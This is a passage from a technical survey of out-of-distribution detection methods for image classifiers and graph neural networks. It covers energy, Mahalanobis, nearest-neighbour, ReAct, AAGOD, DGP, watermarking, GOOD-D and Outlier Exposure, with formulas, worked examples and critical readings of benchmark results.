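| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
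| Energy | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |

The result for flowers is worse than chance, so the classifier tended to be more confident about a flower than about a leaf. Reversing the score would improve detection of flowers but worsen detection of textures, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which to expect. Fine-tuning the network with an energy loss raised all three figures above 93%, but that is no longer a post-hoc method. These results show that high accuracy on a narrow task is no evidence that the model's confidence will reveal OOD inputs, though they come from one network on one dataset and don't show that the scores usually fail this badly.

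### Distances between features

Softmax confidence, ODIN and energy all start from the logits, which keep only one number per class. The features usually contain more. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's feature vector $h(x)$ is from the training classes. They first compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all the classes:

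$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h(x_i)-\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

The score is then the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$S(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the class average is (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both a Euclidean distance of 2 from the average, but their scores are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16.

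Once the class averages and covariance are available, the amount of computation per query depends on the implementation. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, multiplying by the full inverse covariance matrix separately for each class takes about 4.2 billion multiplications, roughly as many as a forward pass of ResNet-50. That probably explains most of the 113% overhead reported for Mahalanobis++. Factoring the inverse matrix in advance, transforming each feature vector once and comparing it with transformed class averages gives the same score with about six million multiplications.

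A poor covariance estimate can ruin the score. If the true variance of the second feature above is 0.25 but is estimated as 0.01 from a small sample, the score of (0, 2) becomes 400, and harmless variation in that direction will look out-of-distribution. With too few examples, the covariance matrix has no inverse. A hospital with 1,500 labelled scans in five classes can estimate variation in at most 1,495 directions, too few for 2,048 features. It could add a small constant to each variance or use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with no observed variation, but then the score depends partly on that choice.

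The assumption that each class's features are normally distributed can also fail. Lee and colleagues motivate it by showing that normally distributed classes with the same covariance would give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, but softmax probabilities don't imply that the features are normally distributed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of each class for normality and rejected the assumption. With an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they report an average AUROC of 55.5% for the Mahalanobis score, which they attribute to the large number of classes and the complexity of the data.

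The original results were much better, partly because Lee and colleagues added an input perturbation like ODIN's and combined scores from several layers, with weights fitted on validation examples. On a CIFAR-10 network tested with images of house numbers, their plain score accepted 45.5% of OOD images at the usual threshold, compared with 13.5% for ODIN. Their rate fell to 3.6% only with both additions.

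The final features may have lost whatever is new about an input, as when the features of dogs fell among those of cats in Li and colleagues' experiment. No distance formula can separate inputs whose features coincide. Earlier layers should retain more detail, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-1K, the version that used several layers had a near-OOD AUROC of 49.7%, compared with 55.4% for the final features alone. Much of the extra detail was apparently unrelated to whether an input was OOD.

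### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbours score avoids both the bell-shaped clouds and the matrix inverse. Sun and colleagues divide each feature vector by its length, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measure the distance from the new input to its $k$-th closest training example:

$$S(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Dividing each feature vector by its length is essential. ID inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD inputs, so two ID vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, take a stored ID vector of length 6, a new ID vector of length 10 at 60° to it, and an OOD vector of length 2 at 90° to it. The new ID vector is 8.7 away from the stored one, while the OOD vector is only 6.3 away and so wrongly appears closer. After rescaling, the distances are 1.0 for the ID vector and 1.4 for the OOD vector. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet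 experiments, rescaling reduced FPR95 by 61 percentage points.

There is a theoretical reason to use this distance. If the $k$-th neighbour among $n$ examples is at distance $r$, and the features have $m$ dimensions, the density of ID inputs nearby is approximately

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r^{m-1}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. (The exponent is $m-1$ because rescaling puts every vector on the surface of a sphere.) A large distance therefore means a low density. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding the distance matches the best possible decision rule for the estimated densities, provided that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ID inputs are rare. The dogs that landed among the cats break that condition.

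Storing the training features for all of ImageNet takes 10.5 GB, but Sun and colleagues got almost the same average AUROC (84.6% compared with 84.4%) after keeping a random 1% of the examples and reducing $k$ from 1,000 to 10. This cuts the storage to about 105 MB and the number of comparisons by a factor of 100. Zhang and colleagues note that the stored features may still be a privacy risk if the training data are sensitive.

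Sun and colleagues' headline result is a 24.8-percentage-point reduction in FPR95 compared with a Mahalanobis baseline. It comes from a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. An operator with an ordinary classifier would have to retrain it to get the same benefit. On the ordinary ImageNet network, the nearest-neighbours score had a slightly better FPR95 than energy but a worse AUROC (84.4% compared with 86.2%). Its AUROC was excellent on textures (97.4%) and mediocre on photographs of places (74.1%).

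### Clipping large activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, start from an observation about the features just before the final layer. On ID images, the average activation is similar from one unit to the next. OOD images tend to produce a few very large activations, and these can raise a logit enough to make the network confident. ReAct limits each activation to a maximum $c$ and then recomputes the logits with the original final layer:

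$$\bar h_j = \min(h_j, c), \qquad \bar f = W^\top \bar h + b$$

The OOD score is usually the energy of the new logits.

For example, suppose an ID input has the activations (0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.2) and an OOD input has (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 3.6). If a class gives every unit a weight of 1, both inputs have a logit of 4.0 for it. With $c = 1$, the ID logit falls only to 3.7, while the OOD logit falls to 1.4.

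ReAct needs the features, the weights of the final layer and some ID inputs for choosing $c$. The extra work per query is small, since only the final layer runs twice. Sun and colleagues set $c$ at the 90th percentile of ID activations, so that 10% of them are clipped. The choice matters, as their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet show:

| Percentile used for $c$ | FPR95 | ID accuracy with clipped features |
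|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 90 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65 | 74.6% | 67.1% |

Clipping too much destroys information that distinguishes ID inputs. The operator can easily avoid the loss of accuracy by using the clipped features for detection and the original ones for prediction. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise in place of OOD data, which is more realistic than tuning on the test datasets. ASH, a later method in the same family, removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

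### How the scores compare

The table gives AUROC figures from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
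| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

Most of the progress on ImageNet is on far-OOD images. ASH beats softmax confidence by more than ten points there, but by only about two points on near-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, ASH is the worst of the seven and nearest neighbours is the best. An operator whose likely OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data will probably gain little from switching formulas.

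These figures somewhat favour methods with settings to tune. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings using OOD validation images, and for ImageNet those images came from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets, though from different classes. This is much better than tuning on the test set, but an operator may have no OOD examples. Softmax confidence and energy need no tuning, which is a good reason to try them first.

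The ranking also depends on the network. ReAct and ASH did much worse on two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, than on the ResNet. A relative version of the Mahalanobis score, which also uses the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training data, worked better on the transformers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers designed most post-hoc scores around convolutional networks such as ResNets.

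More recent work has not found a clearly best method. *CORE* and *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that results depend on the architecture, the dataset and the training recipe. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on ID classes is the wrong tool for the task. For now, it seems reasonable to start with softmax confidence and energy, add ReAct for a convolutional network and nearest neighbours if training features are available, and test them all on the model in question.

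### Carrying energy across a graph

These formulas score each input separately. In a social or citation network, the inputs are nodes with links between them, and a node's neighbours may provide evidence about it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, use this in a method called GNNSafe. It computes the energy of every node from the logits of a trained GNN, then repeatedly mixes each node's energy with the average of its neighbours':

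$$E_i^{(t)} = \alpha E_i^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} E_j^{(t-1)}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$ and $d_i$ is their number. Wu and colleagues mostly use $\alpha = 0.5$ and two rounds of mixing. The method needs the logits and the list of links, but no further training. Each round takes about one addition per link in each direction. The method does not help with a collection of separate molecules, because no links connect the molecules.

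Suppose a node has an energy of −3 and its three neighbours have energies of −6, −7 and −8. The neighbours' average is −7, so after one round the node's energy is −5. This is a useful correction if the node is an ordinary one with an unusual score, but it helps hide a fraudulent account that has linked itself to ordinary customers. Mixing helps when linked nodes are usually all ID or all OOD, and hurts when OOD nodes are scattered among ID ones.

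Some of Wu and colleagues' tests were favourable to mixing because no OOD node had an ID neighbour. On the citation network Cora, they generated the OOD nodes as a separate graph, and mixing raised the AUROC of energy from 71.7% to 87.5%. When the OOD nodes were instead papers from held-out classes in the same graph, the AUROC rose only from 91.4% to 92.8%, though it had less room to improve. In a larger citation network, with papers published after 2017 as OOD data, mixing raised the AUROC from 64.2% to 71.1%, but the detector still accepted 87% of the OOD papers at the usual threshold.

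Wu and colleagues tried up to 64 rounds and found that detection first improved and then declined, as the scores of different nodes became too similar to tell apart.

*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem, caused by extreme scores. Energy has no upper or lower limit, and adding a constant to all of a node's logits changes its energy without changing its predicted class. Suppose an OOD node with an energy of −3 has four ID neighbours, three at −6 and one at −26 because of such a shift. The neighbours average −11, so after one round of mixing the OOD node's energy is −7, lower than that of a typical ID node. Yang and colleagues reduce these extremes by adding two terms to the training loss. This cut FPR95 from 73.2% to 25.6% on Cora's generated graph, but it requires retraining the network. Someone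 who can't retrain can still look for extreme energies before mixing and compare the detector's results with and without mixing.

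## Changing the data while the model stays frozen

Most of the formulas in the previous section score an input without changing it. ODIN alters each image first, but it must compute gradients for every query to do so. A data-modification method learns how to change inputs once, before deployment, so that the frozen model's scores better separate ID from OOD inputs. For images, the change can be a single pattern added to every picture. Graphs differ in size and their nodes have no fixed order, so no single matrix would fit them all. The usual approach is to train a small network that computes new edge weights for each graph.

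### How AAGOD reweights a graph

Guo and colleagues proposed AAGOD, the best-known method of this kind for graphs, in *A Data-centric Framework to Endow Graph Neural Networks...* (2023). *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a benchmark of graph detectors, calls AAGOD's two parts the "Learnable Amplifier Generator", which produces the edge weights, and the "Regularized Learning Strategy", which trains the generator.

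An ordinary adjacency matrix contains only ones and zeros. The generator is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of a few layers, and its weights change how much each link counts. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, describe a later method, DGP, whose generator has the form

$$W_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([a_i, a_j]\big)$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the lists of numbers that the frozen GNN computes for nodes $i$ and $j$, joined end to end. DGP computes weights only for existing edges, so the work grows with the number of edges and not with the square of the number of nodes.

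The frozen GNN then processes the graph again, multiplying each message between nodes by the weight of its edge. Suppose a node in an ID molecule has three familiar bonds, a node in an OOD molecule has one familiar and two unfamiliar bonds, and every neighbour sends the number 1. Without weights, both nodes receive a total of 3, so the GNN can't distinguish them at this step. If the generator gives familiar bonds a weight of 1.5 and unfamiliar ones 0.5, the ID node receives 4.5 and the OOD node 2.5.

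The GNN pools the new node vectors into one feature vector per graph, and an existing formula converts that vector into an OOD score. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the ID graphs, which needs no class labels. The Gaussian's mean and covariance should be computed from reweighted ID graphs, because reweighting changes the features.

Training uses only ID graphs. The generator outputs weights, the frozen GNN encodes the reweighted graph, and a loss favours weights that make the graph look more clearly ID. Gradients pass back through the GNN but update only the generator.

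A loss like this can fall without improving detection. Suppose an ID graph is at a distance of 10 and an OOD graph at 14. Weights that halve every distance bring the ID graph to 5, which lowers the loss, but they also bring the OOD graph to 7, so the ranking stays the same. The regularisation in AAGOD is meant to stop the generator from making every graph look familiar in this way. However, because training includes no OOD graphs, the regularisation can't guarantee that unfamiliar edges will get low weights, and experiments are needed to show whether they do.

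### What AAGOD gains, and over what

Guo and colleagues report that AAGOD's AUROC was on average 6.21% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best earlier graph detector, and that AAGOD trained 34 times faster. That earlier detector was evidently GOOD-D, which trains its own GNN by comparing nodes, whole graphs and groups of graphs. AAGOD starts from a trained GNN, so the time saving applies only to someone who already has a suitable GNN.

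The accuracy gain depends heavily on the datasets. Yang and colleagues give results for both methods on ten pairs of datasets, each pairing one collection of graphs as ID data with another as OOD data. On five of the pairs (those with BZR, ENZYMES, IMDB-M, Tox21 and BBBP as ID data), AAGOD's relative gains average 6.21%, which matches the original figure, so that figure presumably comes from these pairs. AAGOD's mean AUROC on them was 81.4%, compared with 77.2% for GOOD-D. On the other five, AAGOD's mean was 76.5% and GOOD-D's was 84.2%. Over all ten, GOOD-D did slightly better. Two of the DGP researchers had also worked on AAGOD, so they had no obvious reason to understate its results, although they were proposing a successor.

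Comparing the results with those of the same frozen network on unaltered graphs shows what the reweighting alone adds. Yang and colleagues used GNNs trained without class labels to match two versions of the same graph. Of the two pre-training methods, GCL alters the graph, for instance by dropping nodes, and SimGRACE adds noise to the network's weights. The table gives the mean AUROC over the ten pairs, calculated from their results.

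| Detector | GCL pre-training | SimGRACE pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen GNN, original graphs | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuned GNN | 77.6% | 76.8% |
| AAGOD | 79.0% | 75.8% |
| DGP | 87.0% | 86.5% |

AAGOD raised AUROC by about four points on average with either network, but it helped on only eight of the ten pairs with GCL and five with SimGRACE. The largest gain was 18.9 points and the largest loss was 9.2. On average, DGP beat fine-tuning with both networks, but AAGOD was one point worse than fine-tuning with SimGRACE, although Yang and colleagues conclude that both methods beat fine-tuning.

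Some of the test sets are also very small. On BZR, the error rates for AAGOD and DGP move in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which implies about 40 ID graphs and, since the test sets are balanced, about 40 OOD graphs. A difference of a point or two on such a small dataset is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### One pattern for every image

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to images in *Watermarking for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They learn a pattern $w$ the same size as the images and add it to every input before computing an ordinary score. For the colour images in CIFAR-10, the pattern has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ numbers, while the classifier in their experiments has about 2.2 million weights.

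The training objective has one term for ID images with the watermark and another for the watermark without an image:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_i \ell^{\mathrm{ID}}(x_i + w, y_i) + \beta \sum_j \ell^{\mathrm{OOD}}(\epsilon_j + w)$$

Here $x_i$ is an ID image with label $y_i$, $\epsilon_j$ is random noise, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms. The ID term makes the network more confident about watermarked ID images. If it were the only term, a pattern that made the network confident about every input could satisfy it. The other term therefore penalises confidence when the input is only the pattern and noise. This is meant to give OOD images, which contain no ID content, low-confidence outputs too.

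For softmax confidence, $\ell^{\mathrm{ID}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $\ell^{\mathrm{OOD}}$ pushes the output towards equal probabilities for all classes. For energy, the losses are

$$\ell^{\mathrm{ID}} = \sum_k e^{-f_k/T_1}, \qquad \ell^{\mathrm{OOD}} = \sum_k e^{f_k/T_2}$$

Minimizing the ID loss raises the logits $f_k$, which lowers the energy of ID images. Minimizing the OOD loss lowers the logits when no image is present. The constants $T_1$ and $T_2$ control how strongly extreme logits count. Neither formula includes the label, so an operator could fit this version with unlabelled ID images.

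Wang and colleagues update the pattern with the sign of the gradient and use sharpness-aware minimisation, a procedure for finding a solution whose close neighbours also have a low loss. With softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, the best amount of noise lowered FPR95 from 48.7% without noise to 38.7%.

The table shows average results over five OOD datasets, without and with a watermark.

| ID data | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
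|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 55.7% → 42.9% | 89.8% → 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 37.7% → 23.7% | 90.6% → 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 83.0% → 80.0% | 73.9% → 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 81.6% → 77.1% | 76.5% → 79.9% |
| ImageNet | Softmax confidence | 54.9% → 40.5% | 88.6% → 91.2% |
| ImageNet | Energy | 52.7% → 43.2% | 86.1% → 89.1% |

Most of the ImageNet improvement for softmax confidence came from two scene collections, iSUN and LSUN, where FPR95 fell from over 50% to about 12%. FPR95 fell by less than three points on photographs of places, and rose from 28.5% to 44.6% on house numbers. An average over these datasets is therefore weak evidence of how a watermark will affect detection of a new kind of OOD input.

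The gains are smaller on near-OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the watermark reduced the FPR95 of energy from 52.3% to 49.8%, and adding rotated ID images to the OOD term reduced it to 47.9%. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of only 53.2% for softmax confidence with the standard watermark on this task, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 88.0% for plain softmax confidence on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. This gap is hard to explain by the different networks alone, so the energy results are probably more reliable.

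Watermarks also improved scores that already modify the input or the features. On CIFAR-10, they lowered average FPR95 from 42.6% to 37.1% for ODIN and from 57.6% to 38.9% for ReAct. Retraining on outliers worked better than a watermark alone. With softmax confidence, a network fine-tuned on auxiliary outlier images had an FPR95 of 21.0% on CIFAR-10 and 60.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42.9% and 80.0% for the watermark. Using a watermark with the fine-tuned network lowered FPR95 to 19.1% and 54.2%, so operators who can retrain may still benefit from adding one.

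### Prompting a fixed graph encoder

In language models, a prompt is text added to the input to make a fixed model do a new task. Cai and colleagues describe graph prompting as the equivalent for graphs, in which the input is adapted to suit a pretrained model. AAGOD fits this description, and DGP develops it further by using the class labels of the ID graphs. (*From Subtle to Significant* also uses prompts with a frozen GNN but refines them on the test graphs, and GOODAT's mask likewise learns from test graphs.)

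DGP trains two generators, so each graph gets two sets of edge weights. The class-specific weights should bring out what distinguishes one ID class from another, such as the backbone of a molecule. The class-agnostic weights should bring out what all ID classes have in common. The frozen GNN encodes both versions, and a small temporary classifier predicts the class from each. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(y_k, z_k^{(1)}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(u, z_k^{(2)})\Big]$$

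where $N$ is the number of ID training graphs, $y_k$ is the true class of graph $k$, $u$ is an equal probability for every class, and $z_k^{(1)}$ and $z_k^{(2)}$ are the predictions from its class-specific and class-agnostic versions. CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how far a prediction is from its target. With two classes, a class-agnostic prediction of 90% and 10% has a cross-entropy of 1.20, while an even split has the minimum of 0.69. The class-agnostic generator therefore learns to hide the class.

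This objective has shortcuts too. Yang and colleagues found that the class-specific generator sometimes gave large weights to all the edges, which gives the detector no new information. They added a distance loss, which they alternate with the existing loss during training and describe as pushing the reweighted graphs away from the originals. Their formulas don't quite match this description, because they define the distance function as the reciprocal of the Mahalanobis distance, which makes the loss pull ID graphs towards the centre of the cloud. That would also be a sensible aim, but the released code is worth checking before reimplementing DGP.

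At test time DGP drops the temporary classifier and measures the Mahalanobis distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ of the two versions. With the sign reversed so that higher means more likely OOD, the score is

$$S = -\left(\frac{1}{d_1} + \frac{\gamma}{d_2}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the class-agnostic part. The smaller distance dominates this sum. With $\gamma = 1$, a graph with distances of 1 and 10 scores −1.1, and a graph with distances of 3 and 3 scores −0.67. The first looks more typical of the ID data, even though one of its versions is very far from the cloud.

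With the GCL network, DGP reached a mean AUROC of 87.0%, compared with 84.5% for SEGO, the strongest of the other detectors tested, which trains a GNN from scratch. DGP scored about 12 points higher than the frozen GNN did on unaltered graphs. In an ablation on three datasets, removing either generator or the distance loss worsened the results. Replacing the pre-trained GNN with a randomly initialised one lowered AUROC by about 10% to 11% on average, which means that much of DGP's success depends on the quality of the network it reuses.

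Even this improved detector makes many errors at a strict threshold. Yang and colleagues use the version of FPR95 that measures the share of ID graphs wrongly flagged as OOD. This share averaged 40.6% for the GCL version of DGP, compared with 59.0% for AAGOD and 66.0% for the frozen GNN alone. A chemist screening molecules with DGP would have to review about two in five of the ordinary ones.

DGP needs no OOD graphs for training, but the validation sets in these experiments contained equal numbers of ID and OOD graphs. Without OOD examples, settings such as $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ will be harder to choose, and the results may be worse.

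### What a frozen backbone saves

As with any frozen model, the most dependable saving is in revalidation, provided that the backbone still predicts from the original input and only the detector receives the altered input. *Optimizing OOD Detection in Molecular Graphs* (2024) groups AAGOD with methods that it describes as redesigning or training GNNs and therefore trading ID prediction against OOD detection. AAGOD can avoid this trade-off if the operator sends the altered input only to the detector.

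Using the altered input for classification as well as detection can reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that watermarks learned for softmax confidence reduced classification accuracy from 94.8% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.0% to 72.0% on CIFAR-100. Watermarks learned for energy reduced it by less than two points on each dataset. Classifying the original image avoids this loss but takes two forward passes per image instead of one. A DGP detector takes three passes per graph, one on the original to obtain the node lists and one on each of the two reweighted versions.

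Keeping the model frozen can cut training time by a large factor but save only a few minutes. On BZR, DGP trained in 7.5 seconds on one RTX 3090, compared with 277 seconds for GOOD-D and 353 for SEGO. On the social-network dataset IMDB-M, DGP took 27 seconds, while the slowest method took 28 minutes and GraphDE, another detector with its own trained network, took 36 seconds. These figures exclude GNN pre-training. Saving six minutes is little reason to choose a detector for someone with a few hundred molecules and one model. The saving matters more with large datasets or frequent updates.

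Tuning can use up some of the time saved. Yang and colleagues consider five values of $\lambda$, five of $\gamma$ and four for each of the two weights in the distance loss. Since $\gamma$ affects only the final score, a full search would take $5 \times 4 \times 4 = 80$ training runs for each learning rate. On BZR, where each run takes 7.5 seconds, that is ten minutes. The other detectors also need tuning, so a fair comparison would include tuning time for every detector.

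As a rough rule, freezing the weights also saves only about a third of the compute per training step. The forward pass, the gradients of the activations and the gradients of the weights take similar amounts of compute, and fitting a change to the input still requires the first two. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes the gradient twice per step, so a watermark step can take more compute than an ordinary fine-tuning step, and any saving has to come from needing fewer steps.

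These methods need nearly the same access as fine-tuning. The operator needs ID data and must be able to compute gradients through the model. For DGP and the softmax watermark, the data must also have class labels. *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks in Real world* (2024) calls AAGOD "post-hoc" because it leaves the trained model unchanged, but a customer who receives only predictions can't fit AAGOD. In the GOODAT paper, Wang and colleagues criticise AAGOD for depending on training data, and the same criticism applies to DGP and watermarking.

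### Whether a learned change works on another backbone

Data modification lowers $F$, the compute per fit in the earlier formula, but it still requires a fit for every model and every update. Reusing one fit across models would save much more compute, but no published study appears to have tested whether a graph generator or watermark learned on one backbone works unchanged on another backbone trained on the same data.

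A graph generator trained with one GNN will probably fail with another. It takes the first GNN's node lists as input, so it can't run if the second GNN produces lists of a different length. Even if the lengths match, the numbers may represent different features. Suppose someone reorders a GNN's hidden units and moves all their weights with them. The new network computes the same features in a different order, and the Mahalanobis distance stays the same once the average and covariance are recomputed. But the generator was trained on the original order, so its edge weights may now be meaningless. Two GNNs trained separately would usually differ by much more than the order of their units.

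A watermark consists of pixels, so it can be used with any network that accepts images of the same size, but it may not help. When Wang and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 watermark for softmax confidence on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 57.6%, well below the 73.9% that softmax confidence reached on CIFAR-100 without a watermark. This comparison is more useful than the one they make, with the watermark's 92.9% on CIFAR-10. The experiment changed the ID data as well as the classifier, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the change of network.

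Watermarks transferred better between scores on the same network. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 40.2% with a watermark learned for energy, slightly better than the 42.9% with its own. Energy did worse with the softmax watermark (28.2%) than with its own (23.7%). An operator who hasn't chosen a score could therefore start with an energy watermark.

Refitting the change for each backbone doesn't ensure similar results either. With the drug-toxicity dataset ClinTox as ID data, Yang and colleagues' two frozen GNNs had almost the same AUROC on unaltered graphs, 57.6% with GCL pre-training and 58.8% with SimGRACE. Fitting AAGOD separately to each raised the GCL model's AUROC to 69.3% but lowered the SimGRACE model's to 55.9%. Both GNNs were three-layer GINs, so these experiments also don't measure how well AAGOD and DGP work on other architectures.

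An operator with an old and a new image classifier trained on the same data could easily run the missing transfer test. They would measure the new classifier's AUROC with no watermark, with the old classifier's watermark, and with a newly fitted watermark. If the old watermark does no better than none, each new classifier will need its own fit.

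## Training a detector

The methods in the previous section change the input without changing the weights. Model-centric methods train a network to recognise unfamiliar inputs. An operator can train a separate detector, which leaves the working model's predictions unchanged, or train the classifier itself on real or generated examples that it should reject.

### GOOD-D: learning from ordinary graphs alone

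*GOOD-D* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) trains a new GNN on ID graphs, without class labels or outliers. The network learns to match two descriptions of each graph. The match should be worse on an unfamiliar graph, so the size of the mismatch is used as the OOD score.

This is a form of contrastive learning, which also trains the network to separate different inputs. Most contrastive methods for graphs create the two versions through random changes, such as deleting edges. Liu, Ding and colleagues avoid random changes because a network that learns to treat aspirin and a slightly altered molecule as the same will ignore a difference a detector needs.

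GOOD-D uses two fixed descriptions of each graph. The feature view is the original graph. The structure view keeps the edges but replaces each node's features with numbers that describe its position: its number of neighbours and the probability that a random walk from the node is back there after one step, two steps and so on. These numbers distinguish a ring of three nodes from a ring of six. In both rings, every node has two neighbours and a walk is back after two steps with probability 1/2, but after three steps the probability is 1/4 in the small ring and zero in the large one.

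Two GNNs with separate weights convert the views into vectors. Let $z_i$ be the vector for node $i$ in the feature view and $\tilde z_i$ its vector in the structure view. The node-level loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, \tilde z_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, \tilde z_k)/\tau}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a temperature, and the sum covers the other nodes of the same graph. (The full loss also swaps the two views and averages the results.) Suppose $\tau = 1$ and the graph has three nodes. If a node's own two vectors have a similarity of 0.9, and its similarity to each of the others is 0.1, the loss is −0.11. If its own vectors have a similarity of only 0.3 and the others are at 0.2 and 0.4, the loss is 0.70.

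The graph-level loss has the same form, but it uses one vector per graph and replaces the other nodes with the other graphs in the batch. For the group-level loss, GOOD-D sorts the ID graphs into clusters at the start of each pass through the data. It then pulls each graph towards the centre of its own cluster and away from the other centres. This is meant to catch graphs whose two views agree but which don't belong to any familiar group.

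To score a new graph, GOOD-D computes its loss at each level, using the nearest cluster centre for the group level. The three losses have different ranges, so it standardises them before adding them up:

$$S(G) = \sum_{l} \frac{s_l(G) - \mu_l}{\sigma_l}$$

Here $s_l(G)$ is the loss at level $l$, and $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are its mean and standard deviation over the training graphs. Suppose the node-level loss averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the graph-level loss averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If a graph's loss is 0.5 above average at both levels, the node level adds 5 to its score and the graph level adds only 0.5.

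Liu, Ding and colleagues tested GOOD-D on ten pairs of datasets. Its AUROC averaged 80.7% and ranged from 61.8% to 99.1%. A simpler version, which gives the levels equal weight in training and adds the raw losses, averaged 78.7%. Nearly half of the difference came from one pair. A general-purpose contrastive GNN combined with the Mahalanobis distance averaged 70.7%, so training specifically for detection seems to help a good deal.

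Training takes minutes on small molecules, but the node-level loss compares every pair of nodes in a graph, so doubling the number of nodes quadruples that part of the computation. At test time, computing the graph-level loss as written makes a graph's score depend partly on which other graphs are in its batch. Comparing every new graph with the same stored ID graphs would avoid this.

GOOD-D never uses the working model, so it can't reduce that model's accuracy. One detector can also serve any number of models trained on the same data, including models that return only a label. In that sense it is more universal than AAGOD, which must be fitted again for each backbone. However, GOOD-D measures only whether a graph resembles its training graphs, which may have little to do with which inputs a particular model gets wrong.

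### Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed Outlier Exposure in 2018. It trains a classifier on labelled ID examples and on auxiliary outliers at the same time, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second, the outlier loss, is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on an outlier $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With five classes, an even prediction has an outlier loss of 1.61, while a prediction of 96% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a loss of 3.69. An operator can use the combined loss to train a classifier from scratch or to fine-tune one that is already trained.

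Outlier Exposure also affects energy, but only indirectly. The gradient of the outlier term with respect to logit $f_k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, and these gradients add up to zero, so gradient steps taken directly on the logits make them more equal without changing their sum. For example, the logits (6, 1, 0) would move towards 2.33 each, which raises the energy from −6.01 towards −3.43. But logits of (10, 10, 10) have the same loss as three logits of 2.33 and an energy of −11.10, so the loss doesn't keep the energy of outliers above any particular level.

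Liu, Owens and colleagues, who introduced the energy score, proposed a fine-tuning loss that does. It replaces the outlier term with two penalties:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}\big[\max(0, E(x) - m_{\mathrm{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{out}}\big[\max(0, m_{\mathrm{out}} - E(x'))^2\big]$$

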